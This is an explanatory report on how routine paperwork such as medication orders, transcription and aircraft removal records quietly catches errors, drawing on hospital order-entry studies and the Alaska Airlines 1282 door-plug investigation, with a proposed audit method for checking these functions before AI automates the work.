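# Hidden safety functions of routine paperwork, and how to audit for them before AI automates it

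## What paperwork does besides keeping a record

Hospitals, engineering firms and aircraft maintenance shops produce routine paperwork such as order forms, visit notes, inspection records, checklists and approvals. They keep these documents to record what happened, and usually count the time spent filling them in as overhead. Some of the steps involved also prevent accidents, in ways that no procedure mentions. Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes a growing share of these documents, and this safety benefit can be lost even if the documents look the same.

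Suppose a clerk on a hospital ward copies handwritten medication orders onto the pharmacy's form. She reaches an order for 100 milligrams of a drug she has copied several hundred times, always at 10 milligrams. She calls the doctor, who corrects the order. A year later the hospital buys software that reads the handwriting and fills in the form. The software copies accurately, so the next mistaken order for 100 milligrams goes to the pharmacy unchanged. The clerk's job description covered only copying, so the project team didn't test whether the software would catch a wrong dose.

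The clerk noticing the dose is an example of a hidden safety function, an effect of a paperwork step that prevents or catches errors but that nobody has stated as the step's purpose. A record is any lasting account of what someone ordered, found, did or decided. A checklist is a list of items that a person must confirm one by one during a task. A sign-off is a named person's signature or electronic approval stating that someone did or checked the work. A catch is an instance of a step revealing an error before the error does harm, and a step's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it reveals. Residual errors are those that pass every check and reach the patient, aircraft, structure or user.

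### Six functions beyond storage

A paperwork step can do at least six things besides preserving information, and one step often does several of them at once.

- A second person reads the content. Copying, coding and filing all put a document in front of someone who did not write it and who may know what a normal entry looks like. The ward clerk is an example.
- The record sets off another action. A trigger record is one whose creation causes something else to happen, as when an entry about a removed part brings an inspector to the aircraft.
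- Composing the record makes the author notice gaps. An engineer who has to write down why a beam is strong enough may discover that she has no figure for one of the loads.
- A signature makes someone answerable. People have a reason to look before they put their name under a statement, and afterwards everyone knows whom to ask.
- The step forces a pause. At a hold point the pause is compulsory, because work must stop until someone has approved it. Even an ordinary form takes a mechanic away from the engine for a few minutes, in which he may remember the tool he left inside.
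- The trace lets a later reader find the fault. When a part fails, an investigator can read back to the repair that introduced the problem and look for the same repair elsewhere.

Helping people notice things as they write is the hardest of these functions to demonstrate. *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that people who search literature and check citations by hand see things they were not looking for and learn to recognise discrepancies. The argument is based on the writer's experience in systems analysis, where he saw researchers repeat an incorrect citation for decades. It concerns research more than forms, and it makes the effect plausible but does not show how often it occurs.

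Triggers are better documented. At one Danish hospital, the trigger was the work of typing the record rather than the record itself. Silja Vase, an information scientist, spent two years following doctors, medical secretaries and IT staff as speech recognition took over transcribing dictated notes. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (2026), the secretaries used to schedule X-rays and other tests while they typed up the notes. The notes still exist, but the scheduling has shifted to the doctors. Some of them now print out records and mark them with a special code so that a secretary can book the tests later.

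People at the hospital could see that loss because a doctor who wants an X-ray has a reason to ask where it is. But no one is waiting for a mistake to be caught, so people may not see when the catches stop. Vase also found that a technical error had kept one department's transcript corrections from reaching the software vendor for a full year without anyone noticing.

### Why losing one layer causes no visible event at first

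The standard account of how organisations survive errors comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote that hazardous technologies have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others rely on people, or on procedures and administrative controls, which include most paperwork. Every layer has weaknesses, so Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because another slice stops the error. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

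Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, lapses and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects are mostly short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. Automating the clerk's copying creates a latent condition because it removes a slice without causing any immediate harm. An audit of paperwork depends on Reason's further point that people can identify and fix latent conditions before any accident, which they can seldom do with particular slips.

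Some invented figures show how hard it would be to notice the loss of the clerk's check. Suppose 100 wrong doses a year reach the clerk and she catches 30. A pharmacist then catches 90 per cent of the other 70, leaving seven. Without the clerk, all 100 reach the pharmacist and ten get through, if the pharmacist's catch rate stays the same. That is a rise of more than 40 per cent, but it amounts to only three more wrong doses a year, some of which will do no harm and some of which nobody will recognise as errors. A manager looking at a year of incident reports could not tell that rise from ordinary variation.

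The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was more pessimistic about overlapping defences. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that breaching one of them "has no immediate, visible effect", so the defences tend to degenerate over time under steady pressure to cut costs. He also doubted that accidents come from chance alignments of failures. In court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, he saw organisations drift towards an accident as many people in separate departments each made sensible local savings, unable to see whether the other defences still held. Similarly, an automation team that removes the clerk's reading may count on the pharmacist, while the pharmacy is trimming its own checks and counting on the ward.

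Safety specialists do not reliably consider the number of layers either. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed quality and safety professionals and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they were quite or very familiar with Reason's model. When asked how the model suggests making health care safer, 89 per cent ticked plugging a hole, but only 32 per cent ticked adding a slice, meaning another layer of defence. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested. Still, people trained to look for holes in known defences could easily overlook the removal of a defence that was never listed.

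### Why organisations call this work non-core

Managers commonly divide work into core tasks, which deliver what the organisation exists to provide, and non-core tasks, which support them. Treating patients, designing bridges and repairing engines are core tasks, and writing them up is non-core. Organisations often use this division to decide which tasks to automate first, but it is based on what a task is for and doesn't show what will happen when the task stops.

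The time paperwork takes is easy to measure, but the errors people catch while doing it leave almost no trace. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* gives figures of up to half of a clinician's shift spent at a computer and up to half of that time spent on documentation. The form that the ward clerk sent to the pharmacy showed 10 milligrams, just as it would have if the doctor had written 10 in the first place. Her correction left no evidence that it had been needed, and no report mentioned her phone call. Reason borrowed a phrase to describe reliability as "a dynamic non-event", meaning that people maintain safety through constant small adjustments, and the successful result draws no attention.

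The delay between the saving and the harm makes matters worse. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes, in industries from semiconductors to oil. When people under pressure to produce skipped maintenance, team meetings or documentation, output rose at once because they spent the time on production, but their ability to produce later declined. In one example, a software engineer skips the documentation to finish on time and feels the full effect weeks or months later, when she returns to fix bugs. The study examined productivity rather than accidents, so it is evidence of the delay but not of much use for estimating the size of any safety loss. The engineer at least bears the consequences of her own shortcut, but when a hospital drops a check on the ward, the saving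 appears in one department's budget and the harm falls on a patient, possibly in another department's care.

### Three kinds of automation

"Automating the paperwork" can mean three different changes. The first removes the document. With order entry, for example, a prescriber types instructions into a hospital computer system and the pharmacy receives them without a form. The second keeps the document but has a machine write it. The best-known example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the clinician then reviewing, editing and signing the note. The third change, which goes furthest, has a machine approve the document as well. For example, a maintenance system could compile the work record, compare it with the instructions and release the aircraft without a person reading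 anything.

What happens to each function depends on which change the organisation makes. The table gives the result to expect if nobody takes special measures.

| Function | The document disappears | A machine writes, a person signs | A machine writes and approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person reads | Lost | Depends on who still handles the document and how closely they read | Lost, unless someone downstream reads it |
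| Record triggers an action | Lost, unless another signal replaces it | Kept if the record is the trigger; lost if the typist was | Same as when a person signs |
| Author notices gaps | Lost | Mostly lost, since the signer starts from finished text | Lost |
| Someone is answerable | Unclear | Kept formally | Unclear |
| Forced pause | Lost | Shorter | Lost, unless the machine stops the work |
| Trace for later readers | Only what the system logs | Kept, with any errors the machine added | Kept, with errors that no person has reviewed |

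Paperwork that a machine writes and a person signs needs the most care, because the file looks the same as if the person had written it. An inspector who checks for completeness will find nothing missing.

A growing minority of doctors already use AI to draft their clinical notes. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, 30 per cent of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20 per cent in 2024. In addition, 28 per cent reported using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19 per cent for drafting replies to patients' messages. AI scribes in England can also produce referrals and discharge letters and fill in the electronic record, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. Take-up was lower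 in Britain, where 14 per cent of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe. About a third of those users met errors often or always, so whoever checks the note now has to look for the AI's mistakes as well as the doctor's.

In aviation, the new products mostly read and arrange records that people have written. General Aviation News' *Bluetail Unveils Addition to AI-Powered Maintenance Logbooks* (2026) describes software that identifies scanned documents and files them by date in an aircraft's logbook, and in November the trade publication AIN (2026) reported on a tool that deciphers handwritten entries and technicians' shorthand. Mechanics still write the records, but these tools can displace the person who used to read the old logbooks. Among manufacturers, Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May,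 and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation among the first intended uses.

### The case for simply removing it

Many people who do this paperwork would say that most of it protects no one, and they have a good case. Forms outlive the reasons for them, some checks verify nothing, and time spent on useless forms takes attention away from a patient or an engine. The AMA's *Slash burnout—and boost patient safety—by ditching "stupid stuff"* argues that clinicians are themselves the essential safeguard, so organisations should protect their time from pointless tasks. Extra safeguards can even weaken a system, as the design researcher Don Norman argued in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), following the political scientist Scott Sagan, partly because a single cause can defeat several of them at once. Even RAND's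 defence of drudgery concedes that some of it is merely drudgery. The studies gathered in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* link AI documentation to shorter writing time and less exhaustion, and one study across several sites found 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

Thirteen minutes in eight hours is a modest gain, though, and the same study found about half an extra visit a week, so some of the freed time probably went into seeing more patients. Nobody in these studies counted the errors staff caught, before or after. The objection is strong enough that an audit must be able to conclude that a step is worthless and should go. But the objection doesn't identify which steps are worthless, and the people who find a form tedious may be the ones who, like the ward clerk, catch errors with it.

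An audit of a paperwork step can proceed in this order:

1. Map who catches errors now.
2. Trace what the record sets in motion.
3. Test whether each signature stands for a separate check.
4. Find out what authors notice while writing.
5. Tell working checks from empty ones.
6. Measure how many errors the step catches.
7. Calculate what removing it would cost.
8. Judge whether a person reviewing an AI draft can take its place.
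9. Replace the check, and only then withdraw the old step.
10. Confirm what the rules require before the change takes effect.

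## Mapping who catches errors now: hospital medication orders

An audit of a paperwork step starts by mapping who reads the document and which errors each reader catches. Hospital medication orders are a good example to learn from because several people handle every order and hospitals have already automated part of the process. When hospitals replaced handwritten orders with computerized order entry, researchers studied what happened to the checks.

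The written procedure is a poor guide to who catches errors. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which procedures describe, from work as done. Wears (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of CPOE*, applies this distinction to computerized order entry (CPOE). A procedure would describe the ward clerk who queried the 100-milligram dose only as someone who copies orders, so an auditor has to watch her work to see that she also catches errors.

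### One order, from the prescriber to the bedside

On a ward that uses paper, a doctor writes the order in the patient's chart. She knows the diagnosis and the plan, and only she knows what she meant to write. David Bates, a physician at Harvard Medical School, cites two inpatient studies in which about half of medication errors arose at ordering, though researchers who watched drugs being given also found many errors in how they were given.

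A nurse or clerk then transcribes the order. *The effect of nursing participation in the design of a critical care information system* describes a Chinese hospital where one nurse copied each order onto the nursing chart, a second nurse validated it, and the pharmacy received it only after both had signed. The doctor wrote only the total for the day, so a nurse also had to divide it into single doses. This led to arithmetic errors, but it also made somebody work with the number. A nurse who transcribes an order knows how the patient was this morning and whether he can swallow a tablet, while a clerk usually knows neither but learns over a few years what the doctors on the ward normally prescribe.

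The pharmacist knows the drug, its interactions and its limits, and sees orders from the whole hospital. She can also learn a lot about the patient from the rest of the page. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* gives the example of a single order sheet for a diabetic man with pneumonia. Besides drugs and blood tests, it lists precautions against falls and a request to assess his walking. A pharmacist who reads these can tell that he is frail and choose what to watch for. If a new system sends the pharmacy only the drug orders, she loses that information, even though each order arrives complete.

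Next, a pharmacy technician prepares the dose. She handles the vials herself, so she may notice if an order takes ten when one is normal. An order can also stop at this step. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a patient who needed antibiotics urgently and got none overnight. A pharmacist had received the order, but the pharmacy dispensed nothing, and neither the doctors nor the nurses noticed.

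The nurse at the bedside is the last person to read the order, so any error she misses is a residual error. She can see the patient, who may have a rash or low blood pressure, or may tell her that his tablets are usually a different color.

### What order entry took out of the chain

In Healthcare Innovation's *The Enemy Is Us*, a hospital reports that over half of the handwritten orders in one 24-hour period were so hard to read that someone had to ask for clarification. Electronic order entry makes orders legible and delivers them at once, but according to the same article, wrong orders arrive just as quickly. The questions about handwriting probably also had an unplanned benefit, since a nurse who calls to ask whether a figure is a 1 or a 7 may also ask whether the doctor really wants that drug.

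Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004), in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, were among the first to describe the loss. They drew on fieldwork in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, and separated errors in entering and retrieving information from errors in communication and coordination. On communication, they argued that designers had treated an order as information to move from doctor to pharmacy, when on the ward it often prompted a conversation in which a nurse or pharmacist could raise doubts with the doctor. The paper was qualitative and gave no rate for the catches that disappeared.

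The same point later appeared in official American guidance. Jones, Koppel and colleagues (2011), in *Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records*, wrote that order entry reduces the number of clinicians and clerks involved and so "eliminates checks and counterchecks in the manual ordering process". Nurses or clerks might have noticed errors in orders that now bypass them.

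To find out how common such effects were, Ash, Sittig and colleagues telephoned representatives of 176 American hospitals that used computerized order entry (*The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, 2007). Of those who answered the question, 84 per cent rated changes in communication as moderately to very important, and 47 per cent gave new kinds of errors that rating. The researchers describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that once an order is in the computer, the right person will see it and act. Long experience did not seem to help, as the ratings did not correlate with how many years a hospital had used its system. The survey recorded one person's impressions per hospital, and fewer than half of the eligible hospitals took part, so it is better evidence of how widespread the problem was than of its size.

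The best-known study looked at a single hospital in much more detail. In 2005, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, identified 22 types of error risk that a widely used system created or made worse at a 750-bed American teaching hospital. Several of them show a check moving or disappearing:

- Reminders to renew antibiotics were stickers on the paper chart. Doctors now did their ordering from the electronic chart and missed them. Of the 261 junior doctors surveyed, 83 per cent had seen an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment in the previous three months.
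- The system showed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order. Junior doctors said that this encouraged them to leave allergies to the pharmacists, which shifted the responsibility without anyone deciding to shift it.
- Only the pharmacy's computer gave warnings about drug interactions and lifetime dose limits. Pharmacists phoned the doctors about doubtful orders, which took time and caused friction.
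- The ordering screen listed drugs in the units that the pharmacy stocked. Doctors took these for recommended doses, so a drug normally given at 20 or 30 milligrams might go out at 10 because the pharmacy bought 10-milligram tablets. Almost three-quarters of the junior doctors had used the display to work out a low dose for an unfamiliar drug.

Koppel and colleagues did not compare the system with paper, and they counted risks that doctors remembered, not injuries. The software was already old, with mostly monochrome screens, so a hospital should not expect to find the same 22 risks today. The allergy problem is still worth looking for in any chain, because doctors and pharmacists could each have believed that the other group was checking.

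Pharmacists elsewhere found that electronic prescribing made their own checking harder. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018) report in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* that pharmacists had to communicate more, partly because they were less able to amend electronic prescriptions themselves. Pharmacists and doctors also had trouble working out the context in which a colleague had prescribed.

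### A ward that swapped the typist and the checker

After a neonatal ward in Hamadan, Iran, gave the job of typing medication orders back to nurses, fewer errors reached the babies. The improvement probably had other causes, although the change should help if nurses catch errors while they transcribe.

Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, studied 158 newborns over two two-month periods, counting errors in the dose or frequency of antibiotics and anticonvulsants. From December 2007 to February 2008, junior doctors typed the orders and a nurse verified and countersigned each one. The doctors found the typing slow and began to resist it, so from July to September 2008 they wrote orders on paper, nurses typed them in, and the doctors verified and countersigned on screen. In both periods the software checked each dose against the baby's age, weight,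 diagnosis and kidney function, and showed a warning with the correct dose if it found a mistake. Only the doctors saw the warnings, because they did not want the nurses to see their errors.

| | Doctors type, nurses countersign | Nurses type, doctors countersign |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 69 | 89 |
| Medications ordered | 2,357 | 2,297 |
| All dose and frequency errors | 419 (17.8%) | 372 (16.2%) |
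| Errors caught through a warning | 106 | 186 |
| Errors a nurse or doctor caught later | 12 | 11 |
| Residual errors | 301 (12.8%) | 175 (7.6%) |
| Warnings the doctors followed | 136 of 312 (44%) | 232 of 339 (68%) |

The rate of residual errors was 40 per cent lower in the second period (rate ratio 0.60, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71). The total number of errors hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from catching more of them. Warnings led to the correction of a quarter of all errors in the first period and half in the second. Overdoses were as common as before but less extreme. In the first period, 16 of 65 were at least double the proper dose, compared with 5 of 67 in the second.

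The study cannot show that the nurses' reading led doctors to follow more of the warnings, because the change of typist came with two other changes that could also explain it. Doctors in the first period saw the warnings in the middle of a long session of typing, whereas in the second they saw them while reviewing a finished order, with nothing else to do on the screen. Countersigning also gave doctors a second look at their own prescriptions before any warning appeared.

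The two periods also ran one after the other, five months apart, with no control group. The doctors were still in training and may have improved or come to trust the software. They also knew that the researchers were comparing the two methods, and they had a reason to make the one that spared them the typing look good. Kazemi and colleagues raise all of these possibilities.

The row for later catches shows that most of the errors that got past the software also got past the staff. After the software's warnings, 313 errors remained in the first period and 186 in the second. Nurses and doctors caught about 4 per cent and 6 per cent of them before the drug reached the baby. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers identified these catches by finding a wrong dose in the electronic order and the right one on the paper administration chart. A nurse who persuaded a doctor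 to correct the order itself might have left no such mismatch. Pharmacists did not join ward rounds at most Iranian hospitals, and the pharmacy did not prepare ready-to-give doses, so two of the usual checks were missing.

The extra transcription also caused errors. In the second period, 22 errors arose because a doctor accepted an on-screen warning but the paper order kept the old dose or gave a different one. No such errors occurred in the first period, when there were no handwritten orders.

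### Order entry still reduced errors overall

None of this makes a case for going back to paper. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled studies comparing order entry with paper in hospitals. Across 16 studies, medication errors fell by slightly more than half with order entry (risk ratio 0.46, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of the studies also counted injuries caused by errors, which fell by a similar amount (0.47, 0.31 to 0.71). The hospitals in these studies therefore gained more from order entry than they lost from any checks by nurses and clerks that it removed.

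The narrow intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirteen of the 16 studies compared the same hospital before and after the change. Seven detected errors through pharmacists' routine checks of orders, which reveal few of the errors pharmacists overlook and very little about catches at the bedside. The review left out studies of children. Error reductions were larger in hospitals that started with more errors, so a ward whose informal checks already work well will probably gain less than average.

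An average can also hide a bad installation. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined deaths among children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialist care. In the 13 months before order entry, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8 per cent), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6 per cent) in the five months after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the children were. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reported on the intensive care unit of the children's hospital in Seattle, which had installed a system from the same supplier. Mortality there went from 4.2 per cent in the 13 months before to 3.5 per cent in the 13 months after, a difference small enough to be chance.

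The two hospitals reorganised the work around the software differently. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days. Before the switch, staff could order drugs for a critically ill child while the ambulance was still on its way. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that had taken seconds to write took a minute or two to enter. The hospital also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy, and doctors and nurses spent time at terminals that they had previously spent together at the bedside. Seattle had prepared sets of standard intensive care orders before the change, so doctors could place many orders at once.

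The Pittsburgh study also differed in covering only children transferred from elsewhere, whom a delay could harm most, and its five months of follow-up included the time when staff were still learning the system. Neither study had a control group. A later review, *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, attributes a rise in deaths after one hospital introduced order entry to a false sense of security. At Pittsburgh, the delays seem at least as likely a cause. Someone mapping the old process there would have had good reason to record that doctors ordered drugs before the patient arrived, even though that habit caught no errors.

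### Making the map

An audit can start with incident reports, but it needs other sources too. According to Nuckols and colleagues, incident reporting alone detects between 0.2 and 6 per cent of medication events. The reports also tend to lack detail. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, researchers could assign a cause in only 31 per cent of the order-entry cases. A phone call like the ward clerk's rarely gets into a report.

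The first step is to follow individual copies of one type of document from the author to the last reader, on a night shift and a weekend as well as on a weekday morning. At each stop, the observer notes who reads the document, what else they have in front of them, and whether they change it, query it or pass it on. The academic studies did this on a large scale. Ash and colleagues spent 390 hours watching 142 people at five hospitals before their survey. A team that wants to automate one form can learn a lot in a few days. Koppel told Relias Media, for its *Study* report on his findings, that a quality manager has to "play minisociologist" and find out why people use the system as they do.

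People work more carefully when they know someone is counting their mistakes. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) used disguised observation in Paris, so staff did not know what the observer was recording. Internal auditors may not be able to do that, but they can at least tell staff that they are looking for errors that get caught, not for who made them. The observer also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for stepping in when a dangerous dose is on its way to a patient.

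Then talk to the people observed. Asking "Do you check the dose?" will get a yes from almost everyone. Questions about a particular occasion are harder to answer out of politeness:

- When did you last send one back, or ring someone about one?
- What was wrong with it, and how could you tell?
- What would have happened if you had been off that day?
- What do you assume that the people before you have already checked?
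- Do you keep any notes of your own?

The question about assumptions is meant to find gaps like the one over allergies at Koppel's hospital. The auditor asks it of people on both sides of each handover and compares their answers. The question about private notes can reveal safeguards that no official document mentions. Jones and colleagues describe a nurse at a US veterans' hospital who kept a notebook of patients' results on a blood-clotting test. A doctor looking at the electronic record might think a patient's result had been too high only once, when her notebook showed it had been too high three times.

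The answers need support from physical traces, since people forget their catches and sometimes exaggerate them. Useful traces include crossed-out entries, returned forms, orders amended within an hour or so, pharmacists' records of their interventions, and a tally of phone queries over a few weeks. Comparing two versions of the same record, as Kazemi and colleagues did with the electronic order and the administration chart, can reveal catches that everyone has forgotten. Sorting the phone queries by topic separates calls that question a dose, which are catches, from calls to decipher handwriting, which typed orders will make unnecessary. The total number of calls means little by itself. In Pontefract and colleagues' study, for example, pharmacists communicated more, partly because the software stopped them from making corrections themselves.

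The table shows a finished map for the ward in the opening example, where software is about to take over the clerk's copying. The counts are invented and cover four weeks and about 1,000 orders.

| Who reads the order | What they know that others do not | Catches in four weeks | Evidence | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, while writing | What she intends; the diagnosis and plan | 9 | Crossed-out doses on the order sheet | Nothing |
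| Ward clerk, while copying | The usual doses on this ward | 6 | Phone tally; two confirmed by the doctors who took the calls | She no longer reads the order |
| Pharmacist, while verifying | Interactions, dose limits, the patient's other drugs | 31 | Intervention record | She receives typed text and can no longer see hesitations or corrections in the handwriting |
| Technician, while preparing | The physical amount | 1 | Interview only | Nothing |
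| Nurse, at the bedside | The patient's present condition | 5 | Order and administration chart disagree | Nothing directly, but she may assume that the software has checked the dose |

These numbers count the errors each person caught, but we can't calculate catch rates because nobody yet knows how many errors reached each person. The clerk's six may be most of the errors that reached her or a small fraction of them. Ranking the readers by their totals would also be wrong. The pharmacist caught the most partly because she checks every order against a reference, while the five errors the nurse caught had already got past everyone else.

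Whether a catch can move to someone else usually depends on what is in the knowledge column. The pharmacist would probably have caught the clerk's six orders too if they all exceeded the maximum in her reference, but she might well have missed doses that are safe for most patients yet ten times what this ward's patients receive. The auditor can check the orders to see which kind they were. A row with no catches also belongs in the map, provided someone really looked, because it is the first evidence that the step can be removed.

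The map will be out of date soon after the change. Jones and colleagues describe a software update that a large health system tested for a year before release. The update moved orders to stop a drug to a less prominent part of the screen. Nurses used to seeing them at the top missed them, and some patients received intravenous drugs for longer than necessary. The guide recommends keeping a log that accepts faults and also vague worries, such as nurses' reports that they have fewer chances to talk to doctors about how patients are responding. Koppel (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, also advises hospitals to repeat the shadowing, interviews and surveys after a system is running.

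### Adding an AI check to the map

AI can now do some of the reading as well as the copying. *Large Language Models for Preventing Medication Direction Errors in Online Pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an online pharmacy's test of a system that turns a prescriber's directions into label instructions and stops when it finds an inconsistency. Near misses, meaning wrong directions that someone corrected before the medicine reached the patient, fell by about a third. The count would fall if there were fewer errors to correct, but it would also fall if pharmacists had begun to trust the text and read it less closely. A hospital that uses near misses to judge such a tool therefore needs a separate count of the errors that remain after checking.

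Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model as Clinical Decision Support System Augments Medication Safety in 16 Clinical Specialties*, compared how well a language model, pharmacists, and pharmacists using the model caught 91 prescribing errors in 40 patient cases written for the study. Pharmacists using the model did best, with an accuracy of 61 per cent. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists alone. This supports giving pharmacists the tool much more than it supports replacing them with it. Even with the model, pharmacists missed many of the errors. The cases were written descriptions, so the test could not include anything that a nurse would notice only by looking at the patient.

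An AI checker should have its own row in the map, filled in like the others. The checker has only the data the hospital gives it, which may include every published drug interaction but nothing about what happened on the ward that morning. The row should also list the errors the checker could introduce. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* calls mistakes that stem from a technology's design "technology-induced errors", and the antibiotic stickers at Koppel's hospital show how easily a sound system can cause them by displacing something else. The row should name the person who receives each warning and what that person is doing at the time. In Hamadan, doctors followed 44 per cent of the software's warnings under one arrangement and 68 per cent under the other, even though its dosing rules stayed the same.

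## Tracing what a record sets in motion: aircraft production and maintenance

The second step of the audit is to ask, for each record, what happens because it exists and what doesn't happen if it is missing, late or wrong. A trigger record can prevent an accident even if nobody reads it closely, but only if someone creates it.

Aircraft production and maintenance depend heavily on such records. Once a mechanic has closed a panel, later workers cannot see what was done behind it, so they rely on paperwork to know what still needs doing or checking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the aviation regulator, has also traced several accidents back through the records in great detail.

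### The door plug on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have kept the plug from moving up were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free.

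The bolts were in place when the fuselage left its manufacturer, Spirit AeroSystems, and reached Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle, on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit's mechanics at the factory had to replace the rivets, but only Boeing staff could open the plug to give them access, and opening it required removing the bolts.

Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever someone disturbed an installation that an inspector had already accepted. This record would have set several things in motion:

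- It would have cancelled the earlier acceptance of the plug.
- It would have listed the steps for putting the plug back, including refitting the bolts.
- It would have specified who had to sign for each step, with a final sign-off by a quality inspector.
- It would have held open the inspection plan that had revealed the faulty rivets, because Boeing's production software blocked the last step of a plan until staff had cleared every record linked to it.

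Nobody created a record of the door plug's removal. Someone opened the plug on the morning of 18 September, and someone closed it without the bolts on the evening of the 19th, when none of the staff Boeing allowed to work on doors were on duty. No inspector checked the work.

The same system could work well when it had a record to act on. It had none for the four bolts, which received no scrutiny, but the record of the five faulty rivets led to repeated scrutiny over more than two weeks. Boeing staff had logged the fault on 1 September. On 6 September, a Spirit contract mechanic and a contract inspector signed to say that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff found that they were "just painted over" and rejected the work. (Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one.) Two days later Spirit declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing rejected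 that too. Managers twice escalated the problem.

People did write about opening the plug, but in places that triggered no inspection. Boeing used a separate messaging tool to chase production problems, and on 17 September someone warned there that if a removal was needed, the removal record had to be written first. The next morning, someone wrote in the tool that a mechanic was opening the door. On the evening of the 19th, staff discussing how to refit the cabin interior exchanged a photograph of the closed plug, in which three of the four bolt positions are visibly empty and the fourth is hidden. The messaging tool was not part of the production record, so its entries could not hold up the aircraft or call an inspector.

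### The short stamp, a second chance to notice

Boeing had another opportunity with the inspection plan that had revealed the rivets. The plan, "OK to Install Blankets", required checks on the fuselage structure before workers covered it with insulation. Staff could not finish the plan on 1 September because the rivets needed repair. They used a short stamp, which marks part of a job as done so that the rest can be completed at a later position on the production line.

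A correct short stamp at each step would have shown that the area around the plug needed checking again after the repair. Boeing's staff stamped every step except the last without making clear what remained. On 20 September, a quality inspector signed the final step after confirming that all the steps for the rivet repair had signatures. She did not look at the aircraft, and the cabin wall already covered the plug. Boeing's review found that its training required the inspector to repeat the checks.

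The NTSB concluded only that a correct short stamp might have led someone to notice the missing bolts. None of the plan's steps specifically mentioned the bolts, although one purpose of the plan was to look for open holes. On 11 September, ten days after the faulty stamp, Boeing staff correctly used the short stamp on the plan for the cabin walls to record that the area around the plug was unfinished, but the wall was still installed.

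### Why nobody created the removal record

Investigators never found out who opened the plug, so they could not establish why that person left out the record. They found that the instructions made the omission likely. The removal procedure was more than 50 pages long, linked to other instructions, and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. A Boeing executive said that whenever the company found people not following the procedure, it tried to clarify or add something, which made the procedure more complex over time.

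Boeing had known about the problem for at least ten years. Between 2013 and 2023 it made 11 substantial revisions to the removals procedure. From 2018 to 2023, the procedure featured in 16 regulatory compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine of these itself, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the other seven. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. None of the 68 alleged violations from the FAA's audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 cited the removals procedure. The FAA usually destroyed such case records after five years, which made it harder for its inspectors to see that the same fault kept recurring.

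Workers also rarely opened door plugs. The factory's most experienced door mechanic usually did it, and he was on leave on both days. None of the four other door workers whom investigators interviewed had ever opened one. But all four had written removal records for other jobs, so inexperience with plugs is only part of the explanation.

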